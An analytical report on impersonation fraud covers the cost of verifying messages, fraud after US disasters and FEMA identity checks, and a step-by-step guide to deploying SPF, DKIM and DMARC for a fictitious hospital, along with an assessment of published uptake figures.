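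At these values, each check costs the person making it $1. The fraudster's budget was based on an assumed price of one cent per text, and a hospital would pay about the same. When an institution texts its patients to save on postage, each patient who verifies the message may therefore bear a cost 100 times the price of sending it.

The $27 billion is 29 times the $920 million that people reported losing to government imposters in 2025. A fairer comparison would account for unreported losses by multiplying the $920 million by 2.4 or 15, the FTC's multiples for all ages.

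| Losses to | Reported, 2025 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government imposters | $0.92 billion | $2.2 billion | $14 billion |
| Government and business imposters | $1.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $29 billion |
| All imposters, including fake partners and relatives | $3.5 billion | $8.6 billion | $54 billion |

Checking everything costs more than government imposters steal, even on the high estimate of losses. Only the multiple of 34 for older people would reverse that, by raising the losses to $31 billion, and that multiple is misleading. The multiples also come from fraud in general, and nobody knows whether victims of fake officials report more or less often than other fraud victims.

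Several changes to the assumptions reverse the result, however. Someone who checks two contacts a week is probably checking messages from banks and delivery companies as well as the tax office, so it is reasonable to count losses to business imposters too. On the high estimate, these bring the total to $29 billion, slightly more than the cost of checking. Assuming fewer checks also reverses the result on the high estimate. One check a week would cost $13.5 billion, a little less than the high estimate for government imposters alone. One check a month would cost $3.1 billion, which is far below the high estimate but still more than the low one.

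Two other assumptions are harder to quantify. The comparison assumes that checking prevents every loss, which overstates its value. Some people check badly, for instance by calling the number in the message, and a hijacked sender like the one at Mobile Commons can fool someone who checks the address carefully. If checks stopped only half the losses, they would be worth half as much. The comparison also understates the value of the checking people already do, because the losses in the table are those that remain despite it. If everyone stopped checking, fraudsters would succeed far more often and send more messages, and the losses might be many times larger. The table can help to decide whether people should check more than they do now, but it doesn't show what would happen if they stopped.

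The averages also hide the fact that checking takes everyone a few minutes, while a successful fraud can ruin one person. Many people would spend $104 worth of time each year to avoid an expected loss of $54, the high estimate for government imposters divided among all adults, just as they buy house insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. The case for checking is stronger for older people, who suffer at least half of the losses to fake officials. There are about 80 million of them, so their expected loss on the high estimate is about $90 each. Checking might be worthwhile for them even if it isn't for a 30-year-old.

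### Herley's argument and the replies to it

In 2009, Herley compared American phishing losses with the value of the time users spend avoiding phishing. He put the losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million internet users. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for about 2.6 minutes. He argued that any advice on avoiding phishing that takes longer than that per year costs users more than phishing does. If every user spent a minute a day examining web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, more than 250 times the losses.

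His example of bad advice was the instruction to read web addresses carefully. It began as a warning against addresses made up of numbers. Fraudsters moved on to misspelled names, and then to addresses that began with the real company's name and ended with their own domain, and each time the advice grew longer. A user who learns all of it can spot some fakes but can never be certain that an address is genuine. The FBI's warning of September 2026 still asks people to check that a web address matches the agency's official domain, and to look out for slight variations and for ".com" instead of ".gov". Checking for ".gov" is a simple and useful test for government sites, but hospitals and charities have no equivalent ending.

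Under Herley's test, security advice must save the average user more than it costs them to follow. He argued that security experts tend to quote the worst case, while users respond to the average. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, which makes the worst case about 270 times as bad as the average one. He also borrowed the idea of a "compliance budget", which holds that people will make only so much effort for security, so each new instruction leaves less effort for the older ones.

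He accepted that much of the advice, perhaps most, was beneficial, but argued that those who give it treat the public's time as free.

Some of Herley's numbers are now out of date. Using the 2025 losses to government imposters, 260 million adults and time valued at $20 an hour, the time worth spending on checks rises from 2.6 minutes a year to about 25 minutes on the low estimate and 2.7 hours on the high one. At three minutes each, that is enough for eight to 54 checks a year. So a weaker form of Herley's conclusion still holds. It makes sense to check a contact roughly once a month, or even once a week, but not to check every one.

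His argument also relied on losses being small and banks refunding them. The average government impersonation complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved about $24,600, and victims may have to bear that loss themselves. The average loss per person understates how much a risk of that size matters, which is also why people insure their houses.

The most useful reply is that advice need not take much time. People can apply the rule "Never move money to protect it" in a second, and it blocks the frauds that cost older people most. In June 2026 the FTC and other agencies ran a campaign called Never Ever, with partners including Google, Microsoft and the American Bankers Association. It listed things that governments and businesses will never do. Such a rule works only if every institution keeps to it, so Herley's test applies to the institutions that send messages as well as to the people who give advice.

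### Whether training helps

If people could learn to spot fakes quickly and accurately, each check would take less time and prevent more losses. The evidence on whether training can teach this isn't encouraging. It comes mostly from companies that send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to those who click.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) tested an optional training page, designed by a specialist firm, in a large, long-running experiment at one company. The page did not make employees better at spotting later phishing emails. In the group that got the training, 801 people fell for two or more of the test emails, compared with 647 in the group that didn't. The researchers could not say why, but they suggested that employees may have misread the page as a sign that the company had protected them from a real attack, or may have trusted the company's security too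 much.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found some support for both explanations. Its study at a partner company, which included interviews with 25 employees, identified the training as a possible source of misunderstanding and overconfidence. Training given later, when employees were under less time pressure, worked as well as training right after the click, and rewards did not help.

These results concern employees, whose employers can require them to take training and can test them again. A tax office or a charity can't require this of the public, and its leaflets are likely to have less effect. The FTC says it has distributed more than 23.5 million items from its Pass It On campaign for older adults since 2014, but that figure doesn't measure how many frauds the campaign stopped.

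Training can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Herley cites a study by Anandpara and colleagues which found that many phishing quizzes measure fear rather than the ability to tell good sites from bad ones. More fearful people will reject more fakes but also more genuine messages. Official loss figures would fall as people rejected more fakes, but would not reflect the genuine messages they rejected.

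### Genuine messages that people ignore

Ignoring a genuine message can cost as much as a small fraud. A driver who deletes a real toll notice may have to pay a late fee, and a patient who ignores a real bill may face a debt collector. The FBI and FTC totals leave out these costs because they count money that goes to fraudsters. If each American adult wrongly ignored one genuine notice a year, and each mistake cost $20 in fees or time to fix, the total would be $5.2 billion, more than five times the reported losses to government imposters. The $20 and the one notice a year are guesses, but even a quarter of that total would exceed the reported losses.

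The evidence that this happens consists of particular cases, such as the missed care at Epic Health, and general warnings like the one from Melear. Neither gives a rate. An institution can find one fairly easily by comparing how many people respond to the same notice by text, by letter and through its own website, or by asking those who didn't respond whether they thought the message was fake.

The FTC sends refunds to victims of the companies it sues, but an unexpected payment from a government agency looks very much like the start of a scam. In March 2025, the FTC began sending 736,375 payments, averaging about $35, to people who had already been scammed into buying bogus computer repairs.

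FTC staff phone older people who seem to be losing their savings to someone posing as the FTC. The employee has to convince them, often while the fraudster is still calling, that the earlier FTC official was fake and this one is real. But the FTC advises people not to trust unexpected callers, and to hang up and ring the agency on a number they know is genuine. A victim who follows this advice has to hang up on an employee who could save their money, and any rescue then depends on how quickly someone answers the published number.

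## Fraud after disasters

A call-back check works only if somebody answers the phone, and after a disaster callers may not get through. On 13 October 2024, four days after Hurricane Milton reached Florida, callers to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) waited an average of 2 hours and 14 minutes, not counting those who never got through. FEMA leads the US government's response to disasters and can pay a household up to $43,600 for housing and up to another $43,600 for other needs, which makes its name useful to fraudsters.

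GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, from April 2026, gives the helpline's record after recent disasters:

| Disaster | Calls that nobody answered | Longest average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes Helene and Milton, autumn 2024 | Up to 77% in a day | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Los Angeles fires, January 2025 | 1% over the rest of the month | Minimal |
| Texas floods, July 2025 | Up to 84% in a day | About 1 hour |

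The phone system also favours first-time applicants for aid, so a survivor who only wants to check whether yesterday's caller worked for FEMA is less likely to get through.

Other ordinary checks also fail after a disaster. Genuine relief funds appear within days of a flood, so donors can't dismiss a charity just because it is new. Survivors who usually ignore strangers expect calls from insurers, inspectors and builders. Their papers may have burnt, they may have no address for an agency to write to, and they need money soon. The Journal of Accountancy's *A CPA playbook to help prevent disaster fraud* points out that fraudsters can target survivors and donors at the same time. Survivors stay exposed for longer, since repairs after a fire can take two to three years.

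### How common these frauds are

Nobody knows how many people encounter disaster fraud. GAO's *Disaster Assistance Scams*, a May 2026 report to Congress, cites two weak surveys. One, by the Census Bureau in summer 2024, estimated that disasters had displaced 3 to 3.9 million American adults in the past year, and that 62% to 77% of them had received a possible scam offer within a month. Only 6.5% of the people invited took part, and a "possible scam offer" could have come from a pushy but legitimate roofer.

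The other survey, a 2025 Harris online poll of 2,093 adults, is the source of the popular 37% figure. The Journal of Accountancy presents it as the share of all Americans who have experienced financial fraud after a disaster. GAO's wording could also mean 37% of respondents who had been affected by a disaster. They made up 53% of the sample, so the share of all adults would then be about 20%. The poll also counted price gouging as fraud.

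Complaints are firmer evidence, though only of what people report. From 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, the Department of Justice ran a National Center for Disaster Fraud that took complaints and passed them to investigators. The department's own totals for it don't agree:

- Over 100,000 complaints, on a Department of Justice page from December 2020.
- Over 300,000, in the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska's *Preventing victims of flooding caused by Typhoon Halong from becoming the victims*, from October 2025.
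- More than a million, in the Department of Justice's *Closing the National Center for Disaster Fraud* (2026).
- Over 220,000, on a Department of Justice page that the department updated the day after the closure.

False claims for pandemic relief might explain much of the rise after 2020, but they can't easily explain a jump from 300,000 to a million in five months. The last total probably includes something the others leave out. None of the totals measures impersonation, because the center also took complaints about matters such as price gouging and looting.

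GAO looked more closely at the complaints from 2023 and 2024 that the center thought worth referring to another agency.

| Type of fraud | Referred complaints, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|
| Identity theft | 2,167 |
| Home repair or contractor | 120 |
| Insurance | 90 |
| Government impersonation | 68 |
| Charity | 63 |

These numbers are small beside the 2.6 million aid applications that followed Helene and Milton alone. Intake staff had no precise definitions, and they could file one complaint under several types or under a vague heading such as "other fraud". The ranking may reflect which frauds people discover more than which are common, because a survivor learns that her identity was stolen as soon as she applies for aid.

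The department closed the center on 31 March 2026, saying that its partner agencies now had their own hotlines and that the closure would save more than $600,000 a year. Victims must now work out for themselves which agency handles their type of fraud, a job the center's staff used to do.

### Fake charities

The usual figure for charity fraud after disasters comes from the FBI's *Beware of Charitable Fraud Related to Mass Casualty and Disaster Events* (2025), which reports more than 4,500 complaints and about $96 million in losses for 2024. The total covers fraudulent charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster relief campaigns, so it could include a fake appeal for a sick child that has nothing to do with a disaster. The FBI's San Antonio office (2025) repeated the figure after the Texas floods without mentioning crowdfunding, which made the total look more like a measure of disaster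 fraud than it is.

The average loss is about $21,000, far more than most people would give to a flood appeal. A few very large losses, or frauds that weren't really about donations, probably account for much of the money. The $96 million total is also 12 times the $7.9 million that the FBI's annual report lists under "charity" for 2025. Unless losses collapsed in a year, the two figures cover different kinds of fraud, and the notice probably includes complaints that the annual report lists under other categories. The $96 million is a reasonable national figure for reported fraud that used a good cause as bait, but it doesn't measure the cost of fraud after disasters.

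Disasters also make small institutions suddenly famous. The Center Point Volunteer Fire Department in Kerr County, Texas, carried out rescues in the floods of July 2025. The Texas Attorney General then opened an investigation into people who allegedly used payment processors to collect donations in its name. A month earlier, a fraudster would have had little reason to impersonate a rural fire department. For a few weeks its name was as useful to fraudsters as a national charity's, and the department had presumably never needed to tell strangers how to donate safely.

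### Fake relief officials

In August 2026, West Virginia's flood victims were warned about criminals posing as FEMA inspectors (Young, 2026, *Emergency Workers Warn Storm Victims To Watch For Scams*). Two months later, Florida's emergency agency posted examples of scammers seeking storm survivors' personal information (Vaughan, 2026, *Beware of storm recovery scams*). Neither warning included a count of victims. The 68 referred complaints of government impersonation are the best disaster-specific figure, and the national totals for fake officials don't separate out disaster-related cases.

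FEMA charges nothing for an application or an inspection, so anyone who asks for a fee for either is a fraud. Requests for personal data are harder to judge. GAO's list of warning signs that agencies teach the public includes people who ask for a Social Security number or bank details after a disaster. But FEMA's own staff ask for a Social Security number when a survivor applies, so a survivor who took this advice literally would get no aid. A better rule, also on GAO's list, is to give such details only when you initiated the contact.

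In June 2025, FEMA stopped sending teams door to door to sign people up, which made one kind of impersonation easier to spot. A stranger on the doorstep offering to take an application is now suspect, although an inspector may still have a genuine reason to visit a damaged house. The change also ended a service that had registered over 52,000 applicants in the four disasters GAO reviewed, a little under 2% of the total. State officials said the teams mattered most for people who are old, disabled, rural or without a phone.

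GAO also found the clearest case of AI use in this kind of fraud. Investigators in one state attorney general's office told it about websites that mirrored the state's emergency page. Some carried an AI-made image of the US vice president and a donation link. The office got the sites taken down, traced the scheme overseas, and knew of no one who had paid. GAO doesn't name the state, but Florida's and California's were the only attorney general's offices it interviewed.

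### Stolen identities

Here the fraudster poses as the survivor, and the agency is the one deceived. Proving that FEMA's messages are genuine would not stop it. The fraud takes only a few steps:

1. The thief buys a survivor's name, birth date, address and Social Security number, often from an old data breach.
2. The thief applies for aid online, giving a new email address and phone number.
3. FEMA accepts only one application per household, as FEMA's *Wildfire Survivors* (2025) reminded people after the Los Angeles fires. When the real survivor applies, the system finds a duplicate.
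4. The survivor has to prove who she is before anyone will look at her claim.

The Los Angeles Times' *They lost everything in the Palisades fire. Then, someone stole their identities* (2025) describes what happened to Judy and Stefan Zweig, who lost their home in the January 2025 fire. A FEMA officer told Stefan that somebody had already registered with his details. The couple filed a fraud claim with help from their daughter, a lawyer. Judy took a day off work to apply again and learned that their address was "locked up" until FEMA settled the case. FEMA allows 30 days for the review. Meanwhile, she couldn't use other services at the relief center because they required a valid FEMA number.

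Then someone who claimed to be from FEMA phoned Stefan Zweig and asked for his bank account details to verify his identity further. The couple hoped the call was real but could not be sure. Calling the helpline back to check would probably have worked for him, since it was answering nearly every call that month, but it probably would not have worked after Hurricane Milton.

An officer told Judy Zweig he had seen five cases of fraud. AsAmNews (2025) reported that FEMA turned away Carol DeCastro, a disabled woman on a fixed income, because of an application her sister said they had never made. A FEMA spokesperson said stolen identities were "not uncommon" after disasters but had no count of them.

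Larger estimates of misdirected money are disputed. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits FEMA, estimated that the agency had made more than $3 billion in improper and potentially fraudulent payments since 2003. FEMA rejected the conclusion and both recommendations. Improper payments also include honest mistakes and payments to people who qualified for less, so the amount stolen could be much smaller. In another audit, reported by HSToday, the inspector general found that FEMA's data system doesn't record aid to individuals in a way that would let anyone calculate a yearly error rate.

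### What anyone counted in four disasters

| Disaster | Applications to FEMA | Applicants who received aid | Fraud figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Helene, September 2024 | 1,515,910 | 815,483 (54%) | No official total |
| Los Angeles fires, January 2025 | 274,663 | 35,027 (13%) | A few criminal cases |
| Texas floods, July 2025 | 10,645 | 3,752 (35%) | One firm's list of suspicious domains |
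| Typhoon Halong, Alaska, October 2025 | Outside GAO's review | Outside GAO's review | None in the official warning |

**Hurricane Helene** is the largest of the four and has no usable fraud figure. Congress told GAO to audit and investigate matters related to Helene and Milton, but GAO published complaints by type, not by storm. The National Center for Disaster Fraud recorded which disaster each complaint concerned, so the Department of Justice could probably still produce a count for Helene. GAO's findings don't link AI to Helene in particular.

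The number of FEMA applications after the Los Angeles fires was a misleading measure of fraud. Circling the News' *FEMA Receives 270,000 Applications from Purported Homeowners* compared that number with the roughly 13,000 homes destroyed and took the gap as evidence of mass greed. FEMA replied that the figure covered individuals and households, not only homeowners. Renters could apply, and so could people whose homes were damaged but still standing. Local officials elsewhere told GAO that many survivors apply to find out whether they qualify. An 87% failure rate therefore can't show how many applicants committed fraud.

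Prosecutors have brought a handful of cases. In September 2025 the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office announced charges over a little more than $40,000 (*Three Charged With FEMA Fraud During LA Wildfire Recovery*, 2025). By December, FEMA had paid fire survivors more than $162 million. Federal prosecutors charged others, one of whom had allegedly filed at least ten earlier applications over seven disasters, going back to Katrina, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. These cases greatly understate the fraud. One state attorney general's office told GAO that an investigation can cost more than the victim lost, so small thefts seldom reach court.

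The only claims about AI in the Los Angeles frauds come from a company that sells fraud prevention. Arkose Labs' *ID theft scammer target wildfire survivors* summarises a television report in which one of its executives described AI-built identities and thousands of automated applications an hour. At 2,000 an hour, a fraudster would submit as many applications in under six days as FEMA received for the fires in total. Software may be capable of that speed, but it can't have kept it up for long against FEMA. The summary also cites an estimate by unnamed experts that about 20% of the aid could end up stolen.

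*Advisory* (2025), from the security company BforeAI, identified over 70 suspicious or malicious domains within ten days of the Texas floods. Only 13 of them were registered in the week when the floods made the news. Apostol (2025), in *Texas Flood Scams Expose Disaster Relief Vulnerabilities, Over 70 Suspicious Domains Registered*, misreported this, saying that criminals had registered all of them in those ten days.

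The list includes donation sites and forms that collect volunteers' personal data, but also sites for flood lawsuits and a shop selling "Pray for Texas" shirts, which may be legal. BforeAI reports that blocklists covered fewer than 10% of the domains. That could mean that the usual defences are slow, or that some of the sites weren't frauds. The advisory gives no figures for victims, losses or use of AI.

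Typhoon Halong flooded Alaska's western coast in October 2025 and left more than 1,500 people without shelter, food or clean water. About a week later, the US attorney for Alaska warned of fake charities and officials, and expected criminals to target the survivors. The warning drew on past complaints to the national center and contained no report of fraud connected with the flood. Such warnings are sensible, but journalists sometimes treat them as evidence that the fraud has happened.

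### Popular figures with no source

Several widely repeated statistics about disaster charity fraud can't be traced to any data.

Collier (2025) wrote in *AI Charity Scams Exploiting Tragedy* that charity scams had risen by 68% in 2025, crediting the Federal Trade Commission but naming no FTC document. The post appeared on 24 November 2025, so the number can't be a full-year figure. Another claim circulating online is that charity scams rise 400% after major events. It comes with no source, starting number or period, so the rise could be from one complaint to five.

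The most damaging of these figures is that 5% to 10% of disaster donations go to fraudsters, because it may discourage people from giving. IsThisAScam's *Disaster Scams* (2026) attributes it to the National Center for Disaster Fraud. To calculate that share, the center would have needed to know both how much people gave and how much went to fraudsters, and its complaint file contains neither figure. Center officials told GAO they were wary of using the file even to estimate how many scams occur. GAO's report, which calls the prevalence of these scams unknown, came out on the same day as the IsThisAScam article.

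Tabiji's *Charity & Disaster Scams* (2026) gives exact theft figures of $18 million for Helene, $12 million for Milton and $4 million for the California fires, "per industry reporting". It also dates all three to 2025, though both hurricanes struck in 2024. An official who needs a number for a speech or budget would do better to use the FBI's $96 million and state its limits, or to say that nobody has measured the losses.

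### What stricter identity checks did

FEMA has tried both loose and strict checks on people applying for disaster aid. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, nobody independently verified the identity of people who applied by phone. GAO investigators applied with false names, bogus addresses and invented stories, and received $2,000 checks. When GAO repeated the test after Hurricanes Gustav and Ike in 2008, FEMA was verifying the identity and address on every application and inspecting homes before approving rental aid. GAO judged the fraud controls significantly better.

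GAO's *Hurricane Sandy* (2014) found that 2.7% of the aid FEMA paid to individuals after the 2012 storm was at risk of being improper or fraudulent, compared with 10% to 22% of similar aid after Katrina and Rita. The storms differed in many ways, but the improved verification checks probably account for most of the drop.

Fraud returned in 2020, when FEMA funded a pandemic supplement to unemployment benefits and launched it in 11 days without clear guidance or fraud controls. Bernard, testifying for the DHS inspector general, described $2.6 million in potentially fraudulent payments in the names of DHS employees. These included payments linked to 1,809 employees who were ineligible or potentially ineligible because they were still working. Checking claims against the department's own payroll would have exposed those cases.

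Strict checks also burden genuine applicants, but there is far less evidence on how much. GAO's 2009 report on Gustav and Ike also described problems with customer service. A later GAO review, summarised by HSToday, found that FEMA had judged about 2.4 million of 4.4 million referred applicants ineligible, in some cases because they hadn't supplied evidence. The 2.4 million includes both people who didn't qualify and people who did but couldn't prove it, and there is no count of the second group.

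Some people gave up because they misread FEMA's letters as refusals. In October 2024, FEMA wrote to hurricane survivors who only needed to send insurance papers. The letter opened with "assistance not approved" in bold type, followed by "no decision". FEMA has since rewritten the letters to begin with what the applicant should send.

Checks that delay aid to genuine applicants can cost more than the fraud they prevent. The three people charged in Los Angeles had allegedly taken about $13,000 each. As a rough illustration, suppose a 30-day review forces a genuine household to spend $100 a night on a motel, and nobody repays it. The household loses $3,000, so a check that delays five such households for every thief it stops costs more than it saves, and the cost falls on people who have just lost their homes. If FEMA later repaid the motel bills, or the reviews took three days, the same check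 would easily be worth having. FEMA should therefore record how many genuine applicants each check delays and for how long, as well as how much fraud it prevents.

The delay caused by duplicate applications looks like the easiest to shorten. A thief who files online from another state can't easily turn up at a recovery center with a driving licence, while the Zweigs went to one twice. FEMA could release a first payment to whichever applicant appears in person and finish the review later. This would take staff time and wouldn't help people who can't travel or whose documents burned. It would also require enough open centers. Since May 2025 FEMA has relied more on centers run by states, without reimbursing their running costs, and some state officials told GAO that they couldn't support a very large disaster alone.

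## Proving who sent an email

The sender's software fills in the "From" line of an email, so a fraudster can easily put a hospital's real address there. Mail providers use three checks to catch this: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. All three rely on the domain name system (DNS), the public directory where a domain's owner lists its website, mail servers and other details. Normally only the owner can change these entries, so a provider can trust that they came from the owner.

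SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message with a secret key, and the provider checks the signature against a public key in the DNS. DMARC compares the results of both with the address the reader sees. Herr and Levine edited the current DMARC standard for the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. The standard came out on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), so many older guides are out of date.

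### A genuine email and a forged one

Suppose a fictitious Ashby County Hospital owns the domain ashbyhospital.example and pays a company to email its appointment letters. A fraudster sends patients a fake bill with the hospital's domain in the From line. He uses his own domain, quickmail.example, in the parts of the email that patients don't see.

For each email, the patient's mail provider does the following:

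1. It reads the domain in the From line and looks for that domain's DMARC record in the DNS. If neither the domain nor a parent domain has one, DMARC doesn't apply.
2. It reads the email's hidden return address, where servers send notices of failed delivery, and checks whether the sending server is on the SPF list of that address's domain.
3. It checks the DKIM signature and notes which domain signed.
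4. It compares the domains that passed steps 2 and 3 with the domain in the From line. If either matches, the email passes DMARC.

| Check | Genuine appointment letter | Forged bill |
|---|---|---|
| Domain in the From line | ashbyhospital.example | ashbyhospital.example |
| SPF | Passes for mail.ashbyhospital.example | Passes for quickmail.example |
| DKIM | Valid signature from ashbyhospital.example | Valid signature from quickmail.example |
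| Match with the From line | Yes | No |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail |

The forged bill passes SPF and DKIM because the fraudster set up both correctly for his own domain. Only the comparison in step 4, called alignment, detects the forgery.

Relaxed alignment accepts any address under the same parent domain, so mail.ashbyhospital.example matches ashbyhospital.example. Strict alignment requires identical domains. According to the IETF standard, relaxed alignment suits nearly everyone, but it is risky for institutions that hand subdomains to suppliers. Anyone who gains control of the DNS for a forgotten campaign subdomain can send mail that passes as coming from the hospital's main domain.

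### None, quarantine and reject

The hospital uses its DMARC record to request how providers handle email that fails DMARC. With "none," it requests no particular handling, so the provider treats the forged bill like any other email. With "quarantine," it asks the provider to treat the bill as suspicious, which usually means sending it to the spam folder. With "reject," it tells the provider that it considers the use of its name invalid, and the provider may refuse the message.

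The setting is only a request. The IETF standard forbids providers to refuse an email solely because the domain's setting is "reject", and without other evidence they must treat the setting as "quarantine". It also acknowledges that few providers take such care. The hospital therefore can't be sure whether a forgery will bounce or land in the spam folder, though either is much better than it reaching the inbox.

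### The rollout, step by step

The hospital could switch on enforcement by changing one word in its DNS record, but doing so safely takes months because it must first identify every system that sends its mail.

**1. List every service that sends mail.** Besides staff mailboxes, this probably includes the appointment company, the billing contractor, the patient portal, payroll, the fundraising newsletter and a scanner that emails documents. The accounts department may know of suppliers that the IT department has forgotten. Each service needs an entry on an SPF list, a DKIM key, or preferably both:

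```
mail.ashbyhospital.example.           IN TXT "v=spf1 include:_spf.remindco.example ~all"
r1._domainkey.ashbyhospital.example.  IN TXT "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkq..."
```

The first line lists the appointment company's servers. The ending "~all" marks every other server as probably unauthorised. The stricter ending "-all" can lead some providers to refuse an email before checking its DKIM signature, and these refusals never appear in DMARC reports. Security scanners may still count "~all" as a weakness, as *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) did for 27% of the organisations it examined.

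**2. Publish a monitoring record.** It uses the setting "none" and gives an address for reports.

**3. Reading the reports.** Participating providers send summaries, usually daily, of which servers sent mail in the hospital's name and how much of it failed authentication. The summaries are written for computers, so the hospital needs software or a paid service to read them. Red Sift (2025), which sells such a service, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is ending its own version and that private companies now provide it. That moves a cost from taxpayers to the institution.

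Some failures will be forgeries, and others will be genuine mail from a supplier nobody listed. The standard requires domain owners to fix the failures in genuine mail before they move to enforcement.

**5. Tighten in stages.** All of these records go at _dmarc.ashbyhospital.example:

| Stage | Record | Request for failing email |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | `v=DMARC1; p=none; rua=mailto:dmarc@ashbyhospital.example` | No change |
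| Test | `v=DMARC1; p=quarantine; t=y; rua=mailto:dmarc@ashbyhospital.example` | No change, but some mailing lists may adapt |
| Quarantine | `v=DMARC1; p=quarantine; rua=mailto:dmarc@ashbyhospital.example` | Treat as suspicious |
| Reject | `v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:dmarc@ashbyhospital.example` | Treat as invalid |

The "t=y" flag, new in 2026, replaces a "pct" setting that was meant to apply the policy to only a percentage of failing mail. Providers usually applied that setting inaccurately. The hospital can't rely on the new flag yet, because software must ignore settings it doesn't recognise, and a provider that hasn't updated will probably quarantine failing mail at once. The hospital should reach this stage only when its reports are clean.

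Paubox, which sells email services to American health care providers, suggests collecting reports for 30 to 60 days before tightening. That is too short for a hospital that sends flu vaccination letters every October. According to the IETF standard, it can take many months to be sure, depending on how often the owner sends mail.

It also advises against "reject" for domains whose staff might post to mailing lists, and that describes most hospitals. Ashby could keep staff mail at "quarantine" and send all patient mail from subdomains at "reject":

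```
_dmarc.ashbyhospital.example.  IN TXT "v=DMARC1; p=quarantine; sp=reject; np=reject; rua=mailto:dmarc@ashbyhospital.example"
```

Here "sp" covers existing subdomains and "np" covers subdomains that don't exist, which a fraudster might invent.

Unused domains, such as those left over from a merger, don't need this caution. The hospital can set them to "reject" on the first day, with an SPF record that authorises nobody to send mail. In a scan of about 12 million domains, *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found that, among those with an SPF record but no server for incoming mail, about half already used the record to forbid all sending.

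### When genuine mail goes missing

If the hospital overlooks a supplier and then turns on enforcement, its own letters disappear along with the forgeries. Other faults have similar effects:

| Fault | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten supplier | One clinic's letters go to spam or bounce | Reports show one source that always fails; the clinic has more missed appointments |
| Patient forwards mail from an old university address | SPF fails, because the university's server isn't on the hospital's list | Scattered failures from forwarding servers |
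| Doctor posts to a mailing list | Other subscribers don't get the post, and the list may even unsubscribe them | Complaints from colleagues elsewhere |
| SPF list needs more than ten DNS lookups | SPF returns an error | Reports show SPF errors |
| Two DMARC records for one domain | Providers ignore both | Reports stop arriving |

The first fault can go unnoticed for weeks. A provider that puts an email in the spam folder doesn't tell the sender. If it refuses the email, the notice goes to the hidden return address, which the appointment company may run, so the hospital may never see it. Suppose a clinic sends 400 emails a month and they all go to spam for six weeks, about 600 in total. Even if nine in ten patients learn of their appointment another way, about 60 will miss it. The hospital should track missed appointments at each clinic after every change.

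A DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, so the IETF standard forbids domains at "reject" from relying on SPF alone. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026), a scan by a company that sells DMARC monitoring, found that 43% of domains with a DMARC record had SPF but no DKIM key. The true share is lower because the scanner tried only six common key names. The scan also found that 4.8% of domains with SPF exceeded its ten-lookup limit, which is easy to do when every supplier adds at least one lookup.

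### Uptake depends on who is counted

Published figures for DMARC uptake range from 15% to over 50%, mainly because they count different sets of domains. The vendor EasyDMARC (2026) looked at the 1.8 million most popular domains, while Red Sift looked at 73.3 million. Two smaller counts can be used to check these figures. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* used data from a university-backed measurement project. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) covered the top 100,000 domains, and Palisade could observe 99,300 of them, according to its article for the Internet Society.

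| Source | Domains | Have a record | Enforce | Enforcing share of those with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, August 2026 | 0.1 million | 58% | 37% | 64% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 1 million | 46% | 22% | 47% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% | 44% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% | 42% |
| Red Sift, December 2025 | 73.3 million | 14.9% | 2.5% at "reject" | Not comparable |

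The three large vendor figures are consistent if each longer list roughly contains the next shorter one. EasyDMARC counted about 938,000 records and DMARCguard about 1.67 million. On that assumption, 733,000 of the 3.7 million domains that only DMARCguard covered had records, or 20%. The same subtraction gives about 14% for the domains that only Red Sift covered. DMARC is more common on popular sites than on obscure ones, most of which don't have it.

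Berezin defines enforcement a little more strictly than the others, leaving out domains that apply their policy to only some messages. His result is still close to EasyDMARC's, which suggests that the vendors' counts are sound even though the vendors have a product to sell. Counts of SPF are also close, with the academic study *Lazy Gatekeepers* finding it on 56.5% of about 12 million domains and DMARCguard on 56.0% of 5.5 million.

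Raw counts of DMARC records are harder to interpret than shares. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026) describes quarterly surges of up to millions of records, many of which later disappeared. Such surges can occur because a single large operator can publish records for all its domains at once. Counting messages instead of domains gives a different result. DMARCguard cites the network company Cloudflare's finding that 89% of the messages it processed in early 2026 passed DMARC. Large senders account for most email, and a fraudster's correctly configured domain counts as a pass.

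### Hospitals, charities and councils

A regulator needs to know how its own institutions do, and here the figures are poorer. *Major healthcare providers leave email systems open to phishing risk* (Williams, 2025) reports on an EasyDMARC study of 4,100 hospitals and clinics in the United States and Europe. Among the world's 100 highest-ranked providers, 65% had a DMARC record, up from 62% a year earlier. An earlier survey in Security Magazine found records on 42% of American hospital and clinic domains. It reported 18% at "reject" and 5% at "quarantine", so about 23% were enforcing. Small county hospitals probably do worse than the world's top 100.

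These are still large gains. HIPAA Journal reported that in an early study of 928 large health care companies, 13% had a record and 1.7% rejected failing mail.

A popular figure for DMARC enforcement in American health care, 11%, is out of date. AutoSPF's *DMARC Adoption Benchmarks by Industry* lists it next to 92% for the federal government. The same 11% appears in MediaPost's *A D for DMARC*, an article from when the federal figure was 73%. AutoSPF seems to have updated the federal figure but not the health care one.

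There is no separate count for charities. The nearest substitute is DMARCguard's finding that 40.6% of .org domains had records, but anyone can register a .org domain.

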